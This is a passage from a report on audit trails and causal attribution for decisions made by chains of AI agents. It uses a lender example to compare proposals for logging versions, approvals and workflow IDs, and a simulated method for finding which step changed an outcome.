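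*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) goes further and asks developers to log rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information on decisions. Software can record a rejected plan if the agent writes it down. But influence has to be estimated, so a log entry about it is an explanation and needs the same tests as a SHAP value.

Even when logs are detailed, a wrong decision may not be visible in any one of them. Suppose the search returns two people, the first agent picks the wrong one, and its summary leaves out the name. The search tool's log shows a correct response to a vague query, the second agent's log shows a sensible recommendation based on the summary, and the third agent's log shows an authorised letter. Staff can find the mistake only by comparing the search results with the summary passed to the second agent.

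Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, identifies three ways agents break decision records: the decision spreads over several agents, the evidence ends up in separate systems, and nobody can say who was responsible. A shared identifier helps connect the separated evidence. In the audit record proposed by *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), each task has its own ID, the ID of the task that called it and the ID of the whole workflow, so staff can reassemble the sequence. Under the Singapore Consensus, the operator of the software that coordinates the agents is responsible for keeping the audit trails coherent. If an outside vendor runs one of the agents, the operator also needs a contract that gives it access to the vendor's records.

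### Audit trails and causal attribution

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes an audit trail that covers more than individual decisions. In one scenario, a bank's chatbot recommends a mortgage that the bank's underwriters later find unsuitable for the customer. Investigators need to know which model version and prompt template were in use, which customers the bank had enabled the chatbot for, and who had approved enabling it. The trail would record approvals and waivers as separate events and track versions of prompts, document indexes and safety rules. It would start with the original training data and include handoffs between companies.

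Such a trail can show every step and approval without showing which step made the difference. Mahale tries to identify that step by rerunning steps, and tests the method on an artificial chain of four. In the lender's terms, steps 1 and 3 are irrelevant lookups, step 2 retrieves a bureau report, and step 4 makes a recommendation that follows the report 90% of the time. Apart from that link, each step returns 0 or 1 at random. The outcome is the average of steps 2 and 4. In one run both returned 1, so the outcome was 1.

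An investigator can rerun one step, then rerun all later steps with either new random values or the original ones. The table shows the average change in the outcome.

| Step rerun | New random values | Original random values |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Irrelevant lookup | −0.50 | 0 |
| 2. Bureau report | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 3. Irrelevant lookup | −0.05 | 0 |
| 4. Recommendation | −0.05 | −0.05 |

Rerunning step 1, the irrelevant lookup, with new random values also changes the bureau report that follows, so the lookup appears to matter exactly as much as the report. Reusing the original random values from the log removes this error.

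A zero in the last column can still mean that two opposite effects cancelled out. That happens here in about one run in ten, when the recommendation contradicts the report and the outcome is 0.5 regardless of the report. If the investigator instead holds the recommendation fixed, changing the report changes the outcome by 0.25 on average.

Mahale also compared this method with an earlier rule by Shah, which selects the last step that still has a measurable effect. In 60 runs, Shah's rule always selected the recommendation, while Mahale's method selected the bureau report 52 times. Both results are valid because Shah's rule identifies when the outcome became settled, while Mahale's method identifies the step that contributed most to it. A lender that reports "the cause" of a refusal therefore has to say which it means. If a stranger's missed payment led to the refusal, Mahale's method is more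 likely to direct staff to the bureau report.

Rerunning a real agent is harder than rerunning the artificial chain. Repeating a step could send a second letter, so staff would need stored or simulated tool responses, and Shah's work covers only simulated tools. Changing a step may also lead the agent to write a different prompt for the next step, and the original random values then no longer reliably correspond to the same choices.

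| Proposal | What it would give the lender | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Ojewale and colleagues | A history of versions, settings and approvals | An open-source Python library, built as a proof of concept |
| Solozobov | An extension of the Decision Event Schema to agents | An analytical comparison, with no test on real logs |
| Mahale | An estimate of which step changed the outcome | Calculations and simulations on the artificial chain |

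In Solozobov's comparison, a rule engine fills five of the schema's six groups of fields and a system of agents fills none. Solozobov based these scores on reasoning about typical designs, so a carefully instrumented set of agents might fill some. Mahale also designed an experiment to check whether the steps that current monitoring tools highlight are the ones that change outcomes. The design is public, but Mahale hasn't run the experiment because it needs a live system that makes regulated decisions, and none was available.
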